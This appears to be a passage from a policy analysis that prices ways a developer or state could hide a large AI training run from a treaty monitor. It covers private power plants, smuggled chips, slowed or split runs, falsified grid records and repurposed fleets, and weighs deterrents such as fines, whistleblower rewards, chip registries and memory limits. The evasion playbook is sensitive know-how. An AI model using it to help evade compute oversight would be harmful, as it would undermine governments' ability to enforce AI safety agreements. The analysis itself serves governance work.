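Private power costs little compared with the chips it runs. *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), from the investment bank Lazard, puts the cost of electricity from a new combined-cycle gas plant, which also uses the heat in its exhaust, at $51 to $129 per megawatt-hour, including the cost of building and running the plant. BloombergNEF's benchmark for the same type of plant is $102, according to Energy Central's *Battery Storage Costs Hit Record Lows*.

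A small hidden site would more likely use simple-cycle turbines or engines. Lazard gives $144 to $276 for gas plants that run only during peak demand. That range is probably too high for a data center's generators, which would run day and night and so spread the construction cost over far more hours.

The 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier examples uses 91 GWh. At an assumed grid price of $80 per megawatt-hour, roughly what American factories pay, that electricity costs $7.3 million. At Lazard's prices, it would cost $4.6 million to $12 million from combined-cycle plants and $13 million to $25 million from peaking plants. The 32,000 H100s cost $1.6 billion, so even the most expensive electricity would cost less than 2% as much as the chips.

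Electricity costs more relative to the chips if the chips stay useful after the run. Over an assumed life of four years, 90 days of use accounts for about $100 million of their price. Grid electricity costs about 7% of that amount.

Prices per megawatt-hour also spread the plant's cost over decades of operation, but a developer who needs the plant for 90 days still has to buy or lease all of it. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that a power plant for an off-grid data center costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity. A 42 MW site has about 35 MW of IT capacity, so its plant would cost about $175 million, and perhaps more because small plants lack economies of scale. The gas for the whole run would cost about $3 million at the fuel price Lazard assumes.

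Raising that $175 million could be harder for a hidden project. Holbrook and colleagues explain that lenders want a long-term contract with a reliable customer before they finance such a plant. A developer who can't reveal the customer would probably have to pay in cash. The developer would also have to wait for an air permit, which can take a year or more even in the fastest American states.

Unreliable power is a smaller problem. Some off-grid projects plan to run only 99% of the time, so a 90-day run would lose about one day.

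### What smuggled chips cost

A developer that can buy chips legally pays the normal price, even if it intends to hide the run. American export controls often prevent buyers in China from purchasing chips legally, and most of the evidence on black-market chips comes from their purchases.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. It combines two calculations. One starts from chips that allegedly left legal supply chains, assumes that investigators and journalists notice about a quarter of such cases, and gives a median of 530,000. The other multiplies the number of Chinese resellers by their likely sales and gives 700,000. The share of cases that goes unnoticed is a guess based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it accounts for much of the estimate's wide range.

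The American think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 169,000. The estimates are similar but not fully independent, because Epoch AI based its reseller calculation on the CNAS model. Customs data give a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

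Markups in China have grown as enforcement has tightened. In July 2025 DIGITIMES reported that servers with eight B200 chips cost about 50% more there than the standard price. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, published by The Standard, reported that by April 2026 a server with the newer B300 chips cost about $1 million, nearly double the price a few months earlier. Benzinga, which relays the same Reuters reporting, gives an American price of about $550,000. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* compares that $1.1 million with an American price of about $400,000. These figures put the markup on a B300 server in 2026 between about 80% and 175%.

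Markups also vary between individual deals. In the cases Epoch AI lists, one broker resold 4,800 chips worth $180 million for $230 million, a markup of 28%. Another roughly doubled the price of about 2,000 chips.

Older chips are also getting more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that servers with five-year-old A100s have tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. Even at that price, if a server holds eight chips, it costs about $33,000 per H100-equivalent, slightly less than the American defendant paid per chip for new H100 servers.

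The number of chips a developer needs may be a bigger obstacle than their price. Only two of the individual diversion cases on Epoch AI's list involve more than the 32,000 H100-equivalents that a 90-day run requires. One is an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion in Super Micro servers, and the other concerns Megaspeed, the Singaporean company whose subsidiary allegedly ran chips for Alibaba in Malaysia. Together they make up nearly 90% of the documented total. But a developer who trained for 740 days would need only 3,900 H100s, fewer than the first broker sold.

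Smaller purchases are common. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million within about six months. The sellers bundled the chips into larger contracts. Sixteen H100s, enough for one of Rahman's nodes, would fit easily into such a contract.

Prosecutors have pursued several large cases in 2026. In October, a contractor pleaded guilty in the Super Micro case. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that, according to the indictment, he helped set up dummy servers to fool an American inspector. Super Micro is not a defendant. Also in October, American authorities arrested a businessman over $300 million worth of servers. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that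 Taiwan had indicted nine people over B300 exports a month earlier.

In November the US government announced a criminal investigation of Megaspeed but no charges against the company. By then the government had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

These cases took a long time to build. The alleged Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, and prosecutors brought charges in March 2026. A developer who received chips at the start could have finished even a 740-day run before the charges.

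### One 10^26 FLOP run, priced six ways

The comparison below uses these assumptions:

- An H100 costs $50,000 installed, runs at 40% utilization and draws 1.3 kW, including overheads.
- A building costs $12 million per megawatt of IT capacity, the price Epoch AI gives for American data centers.
- Grid electricity costs $80 per megawatt-hour.
- An islanded site costs an extra $5 million to $8 million per megawatt of IT capacity. The upper figure comes from the statement by Holbrook and colleagues that data centers with on-site power commonly cost more than $20 million per megawatt in total.
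- Splitting the run across eight sites takes 1 to 1.5 times as much compute.
- The small nodes cost what Rahman estimates, plus up to $690 million for rooms, technicians and electricity.
- Chips last four years, and buildings and power plants last 15.

"Spending" is everything the developer pays by the end of the run. "Cost of use" includes the cost of equipment only for the part of its life that the run uses up.

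| Method | H100s | Spending | Cost of use | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, one site, 90 days | 32,000 | $2.0 billion | $0.11 billion | None |
| Islanded, 90 days | 32,000 | $2.2–2.3 billion | $0.11–0.39 billion | Waiting for permits and generators |
| Slowed to 740 days | 3,900 | $0.26 billion | $0.11 billion | 650 days of delay |
| Eight sites, 90 days | 32,000–48,000 | $2.0–3.1 billion | $0.11–0.17 billion | Eight leases, teams and cover stories |
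| 4,706 small nodes, 740 days | 75,000 | $3.8–4.5 billion | $1.9–2.6 billion | 650 days of delay and a much worse model |
| Owner's existing fleet, 90 days | 32,000, already owned | Almost nothing new | Same as an open run in that fleet | Falsified records |

Cost of use is the better measure for a developer who can keep using the chips. If the developer has to destroy or abandon them to avoid discovery, it loses nearly all of what it spent. The upper figure for the islanded run is for an intermediate case, in which the developer keeps the chips but can't reuse or sell the power plant.

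None of the rows includes a black-market markup. A developer who pays 1.5 to 2 times the normal price would spend another $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion on the islanded run and $1.9 billion to $3.8 billion on the small nodes, but only $100 million to $200 million on the slowed run.

The slowed run looks cheap because the table leaves out the cost of delay. If software and chips keep improving at present rates, a competitor who started when the 740-day run ended could match its model for about 6% of what the run cost. For a 90-day run, the figure is about 70%. Under the slower growth that Rahman assumes for a treaty, the figure for the 740-day run would be about 39%.

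Hiding the run in an existing fleet adds almost no expense, but the run itself still uses about 69 million H100-hours that the owner could have rented to customers. In 2026, Chinese customers paid up to 190,000 yuan a month to rent a B300 server, according to Benzinga. That is roughly $2 per H100-hour after adjusting for the B300's higher speed, so the lost rent would be about $140 million.

A company that sells access to its own leading model might lose much more. Holbrook and colleagues claim that answering customers' requests can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, 35 MW of IT capacity would earn about $860 million in 90 days. This is an upper limit, since H100s do less work per megawatt than newer chips. A run that wasn't hidden would give up the same income if it used the same chips, so the lost income isn't a cost of hiding the run.

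The choice of chips can affect the cost more than the choice of hiding method. The open run would need about 180 racks of Nvidia's GB200 systems, which would cost $540 million at the $3 million per rack that Epoch AI assumes. That is a third of what the run would cost with H100s. A developer who can get only old chips may therefore pay a larger premium than one who builds a private power plant.

### How the methods combine

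Slowing a run makes most other methods cheaper because it reduces the amount of equipment to hide. A private plant for a 740-day run would cost about $21 million instead of $175 million. Disguising the site as a Bitcoin mine would take about $5 million of mining machines instead of $40 million. Only the costs that build up by the month, such as rent, salaries and payments to a protective host government, would rise.

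Splitting a run across sites, however, raises many of the fixed costs. Eight sites disguised as mines need no more mining machines in total than one large site, but they need eight leases, eight sets of accounts and eight teams who can maintain the cover story. Epoch AI notes that even a developer that isn't hiding may save money by building one data center, because it needs regulatory approval in only one place. A developer using thousands of nodes couldn't maintain a separate cover story for each, and would have to rely on each node being too small for anyone to ask about.

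Splitting a run across small sites makes private power harder to supply and less useful. Eight small plants need eight fuel supplies and eight sets of spare generators, and a developer would gain little by hiding a 5 MW load from a utility that serves many customers of that size. But small plants can avoid some federal permitting. Holbrook and colleagues explain that an American plant faces extra federal permitting if it could emit more than 100 tons of a pollutant a year, and a full review above 250 tons. At the emission rates measured or estimated at Southaven, turbines without pollution controls for a 42 MW site could emit about 190 to 380 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, while each of eight smaller plants could emit only about 23 to 47 tons. The smaller plants would still need state or county permits.

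Old chips save money but make the load harder to hide. An A100 does about a third of an H100's work yet uses more than half as much power. On A100s, the 740-day run would draw about 9 MW instead of 5 MW. The higher figure is close to the size at which the cooling equipment starts to look unusual.

Smuggled chips are hard to hide in a declared cloud fleet because they would push the site's electricity load above what the declared chips could account for. Moving declared chips to secret work avoids this problem and the markup on smuggled chips. A Chinese developer could also avoid the markup by renting chips abroad, though the November 2026 rule now restricts large rentals.

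The cheapest option for a developer without a fleet of chips is probably a slow run at a few small sites. A 740-day run at eight sites would need 3,900 to 5,900 H100s. If the developer paid 1.5 to 2 times the normal price for every chip, it would spend about $350 million to $680 million, between a sixth and a third of what the open 90-day run requires. Each site would draw 0.6 to 1 MW, about as much as a supermarket or a hospital. The slow run's cost of use would be about 1.5 to 3 times that of the open run, and it would finish 650 days later.

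## Which actors the costs and risks would deter

Cost alone won't prevent every hidden run, because the cheapest ones take less money than an open run and are merely slower. A developer also has to consider what it would lose if the monitor found out. Hiding a run is a bad bet if:

cost premium + (chance of discovery × penalty) > gain from the hidden run

The gain is how much better off the developer would be with the hidden run than if it obeyed the rule. The penalty includes everything it would lose if caught, such as money from fines, its chips and its customers. A state could lose trade and even the site itself. Deterrence also depends on how likely the developer thinks discovery is, so a monitor that keeps its best spying methods secret may deter fewer developers even if it catches more violators.

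The gain from hiding a large training run depends on which rule the developer is evading. SB 53 and the EU AI Act allow large runs, so a developer who hides one mainly avoids paperwork, safety work and scrutiny. Under the draft treaty's ban, the developer could not lawfully do the run at all, so it gains the full value of the model by hiding it.

Suppose a forbidden model is worth $1 billion to its developer, and the cost premium is $100 million. To deter the run, the penalty would have to exceed these amounts:

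| Chance of discovery | If the developer keeps the model | If discovery stops the run in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9 billion | $8 billion |
| 50% | $1.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 90% | $1 billion | No penalty needed |

If a monitor discovers the run before training finishes, the penalty needed to deter the developer falls by the value of the model, because the developer doesn't get to keep it. A monitor can't reliably take away a finished model. Barnett points out that ordinary training produces many copies of the weights, and that nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted them all.

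A company would also find it hard to profit from a forbidden model. If it sold a model much better than the permitted ones, competitors would ask how the company had trained it. The company could use the model internally, but that might be worth much less. A state could use such a model for intelligence or weapons research and never reveal that it existed.

### Fines, rewards and threats

Rahman notes that SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million. The open 10^26 FLOP run priced earlier requires $2.0 billion, so even a developer certain to be caught would face a fine of at most 0.05% of that amount. Losing the trust of investors and customers would probably cost far more. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or $600 million on revenue of $20 billion. That is large compared with the cost of complying, but it might not deter a company that expected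 a forbidden model to earn billions.

Larger fines can also raise the chance of discovery if informants receive a share. Rahman recommends copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalty. The reward would be at most $300,000 for a $1 million fine, less than many AI engineers earn in a year. For a $600 million fine, it would be $60 million to $180 million.

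The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of American chip export controls. Rahman reports that the Senate had passed the bill by 2026, but it still needs House approval and the president's signature. If it doesn't become law before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) names three other chip bills that the Senate has put into its version of the annual defense bill, including the Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling.

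Even if the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act passes, it won't reward an employee who reports a hidden run on legally bought chips. Rahman suggests a parallel program to reward people who report unauthorized training.

Fines and rewards matter much less to a government that expects a military advantage from AI. It may value that advantage more than any amount of money, so deterring it depends on stopping the run in time or threatening something it values even more. Barnett argues that enforcing a halt might in extreme cases require military force, and that leaders might be unwilling to commit to using it. But Barnett thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the agreement.

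### Evidence other than electricity

Rahman rates how well six measures would work against runs split across small nodes, and how much they would burden everyone else:

| Measure | Against non-states | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
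| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for undeclared nodes | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These ratings are one researcher's judgment, not test results. They describe how well each measure would work if a government could implement it, so bandwidth limits are rated "high" even though Rahman considers them infeasible because there are too many internet customers to check.

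A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and require owners to report transfers and disposals. Location checks would help verify the records. A trusted server would send each chip a coded challenge and time its reply. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less would show that the chip was at most 1,000 km away. That could confirm that a chip was still in roughly the right region, but not which building it was in. Rahman's claim that a regulator could use the reported locations to track down nodes therefore seems too strong. The monitor might learn more from missing replies, since it would be suspicious if thousands of chips stopped replying at once.

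Rahman also describes a "fixed set" feature that would let chips exchange data at high speed only with approved partners, and says it would block low-communication training. Whether it would depends on how much data the feature still let chips exchange with unapproved partners at lower speeds, because a training run in Rahman's simulation reaches 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 megabits per second of traffic per node.

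Today's chips lack these features, and owners can't add them without suitable firmware, so any gap would last until the current chips wear out. A developer could also combine registered chips with older unregistered ones. American rules require exporters to find out who will use their chips, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) finds gaps in enforcement and calls for stricter checks on intermediaries.

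Whistleblower programs need no new hardware, so they would work with chips already in use. Rahman rates them highly against non-state actors because a large network of nodes needs many workers, though a run on two nodes doesn't. The rating against states is low because one country's program can't easily reach insiders in another. Baker and colleagues consider such programs ready to use but call their effectiveness "unclear" because it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are.

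Rahman gives financial investigations no rating but expects them to easily detect large purchases by private companies. But the $1.6 million needed for a 10^24 FLOP run would look like ordinary IT spending. Barnett adds that smuggled chips may leave no formal records for financial investigators to find.

Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but perhaps less than it seems. Suppose informants, interviews and spies each have a 30% chance of exposing a run. If those chances were independent, the chance that at least one method exposed the run would be about 66%. But a state that picked loyal staff and watched them closely would weaken all three methods at once.

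### What a memory limit would change

Rahman's proposed memory limit would require developers to declare any node with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its speed was within the draft treaty's limit. Many small users would be unaffected, because an ordinary server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes.

The limit would reduce the largest model that fits on an undeclared node from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A developer would then have to overtrain a small model or split a larger one between nodes, and either would waste compute.

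Rahman estimates an increase of about 50% for a 10^25 FLOP run, which would raise its hardware cost from $31 million to about $46 million. An extra $15 million might stop a small company but not a large one or a state. The extra nodes would also mean more purchases to trace and more people who might reveal the run.

However, the limit wouldn't affect Rahman's cheapest runs for 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP. Both use nodes of 16 H100s, which have exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A developer could still break the draft treaty's training ban with $1.6 million of hardware.

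### Four kinds of developer

The table compares a small company with about $50 million to spend, a frontier developer with its own data centers, a middle-sized state without a chip industry, and a major power such as the United States or China.

| Developer | Methods open to it | Ruled out by cost | Unsuitable for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small company | Two to 34 small nodes; a slow run in an ordinary building | Any 10^26 run | It has no cloud fleet and can't control grid records |
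| Frontier developer | Its own fleet; several medium-sized sites; private power; renting abroad | Very little, though thousands of nodes would be wasteful | It can't falsify grid records without a government's help |
| Middle-sized state | A slow run on a military base; false grid records; state-owned power plants | A gigawatt site, in most cases | Foreign companies may control its cloud fleets and chip supply |
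| Major power | All of them | Nothing | Moving abroad or using thousands of nodes adds witnesses |

A small company could pay for a two-node run, which would cost about $2 million including rooms and electricity. But the draft treaty would let states keep using existing models, many of them better than one trained with 10^24 FLOP, so the gain would be small unless the company had a much better training method. If it still expected to gain $10 million after paying for the run and saw a 10% chance of discovery, a fine would have to exceed $100 million to deter it. That is twice what the company has, so the threat of prison for its managers might matter more.

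A frontier developer can hide a run most cheaply in its own fleet, at almost no extra cost, but has little reason to do so under today's laws. A ban would give it much more reason, but it would also have a lot to lose, because it depends on investors, new chips and the goodwill of at least one government. Its engineers would also probably notice if chips were missing. A ban with large penalties and rewards for informants would probably deter most such companies, unless their own government protected them.

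A middle-sized state could easily pay for a 740-day run of 10^26 FLOP, which would cost $260 million, about the price of three modern fighter jets. The state would have more trouble finding people who could train a frontier model. Barnett thinks top researchers are few enough for a monitor to notice if a government recruited them into a secret program.

Whether a state would be deterred depends on what it could lose. Malaysia's data center industry relies on American chips, so the threat of losing access to them is serious. A country already under heavy sanctions has much less to lose. Barnett thinks that diplomatic and economic pressure, or the threat of force, might contain a few uncooperative states but not many.

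A major power is the hardest actor to deter because it can pay for any method and no other country can easily punish it. Rahman concedes that no single measure would defeat a determined state, but thinks several measures together could expose such a state.

The most credible penalty for a major power may be the collapse of the agreement. *Introducing Plan A* argues that China would benefit from a deal because it is behind, and an enforced tie is better than losing. If so, China would risk losing that benefit by cheating. The United States would give up its lead under the same deal, so it has less to lose from a collapse, unless its leaders are afraid of an AI race. Fear of AI reduces the temptation to cheat but doesn't remove it, because each side could still hope to gain an advantage by slightly exceeding the agreed limit while the other obeyed it.

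### Would a small hidden project matter?

Even a mild penalty would deter a hidden project that gained its owner nothing. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China hides a data center under a dam and gains close to nothing from it. The data center has about 500,000 of the world's roughly 200 million H100-equivalents, and about half of the world total is used for AI research. Open researchers can therefore run about 200 experiments for each one the hidden team runs.

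The argument for slow progress is that a secret team can copy published ideas but lacks the chips to test its own on the same scale. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Because the plan keeps adding open computing power, a hidden project falls further behind. Its chips would also wear out, and a treaty would make them hard to replace. A project that needed more than a decade would have to replace them at least once.

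The argument also holds if the project is larger than 500,000 chips. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the team's estimate, with 80% confidence, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power if it began a year before the agreement. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as in the scenario but still less than 1% of the world total. The estimate doesn't account for the chance that a monitor would later find the project.

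The critics' best reply is that better algorithms can make up for missing chips. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen between threefold and 60-fold a year. A project with one four-hundredth of the world's compute needs a 400-fold gain in efficiency to do what all of it could have done at the start. How long that takes depends on the pace of progress:

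| Annual gain in efficiency | Time to gain 400-fold |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold, Rahman's assumption under a treaty | 15 years |
| 3-fold | 5.5 years |
| 60-fold | 1.5 years |

These times depend on the hidden team keeping up the pace, whether through its own research or published work.

A sudden algorithmic breakthrough could be faster still. The commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* assumes that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. At that rate, 25 years of brain activity takes about 8 × 10^23 operations, less than the draft treaty's limit for a single training run. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, and nobody knows how to write an algorithm that learns as efficiently. But if someone found one, a few server racks might be enough.

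The post's author replies that this is a reason to restrict algorithms and expand open computing, as the plan does. The commenter asks what would stop a secret team from rediscovering the restricted algorithms.

Barnett describes another shortcut, in which a hidden project obtains a model that can do AI research. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running one takes only a few. If each copy needed eight chips, 500,000 chips could run 62,500 copies, which might find better algorithms without another large training run.

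The two sides disagree mainly about how soon university-scale hardware will be able to train a dangerous AI. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that agreements of this kind become impossible once it can. The plan aims to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026), 11 years after the agreement in the scenario. By the simple calculation above, a hidden team would need 15 years if efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, but only about 5.5 years if it kept growing threefold. The case for slow progress therefore depends as much on controlling research as on counting chips. Research needs little electricity, so monitoring power use would not help enforce that part of the agreement.

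*Additional research for Plan A* reports an objection to expanding open computing from the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because companies or governments could quickly redirect them to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. Allowing less open computing would reduce that danger but make a hidden project more valuable, because 100,000 secret chips give a larger advantage when everyone else has fewer.
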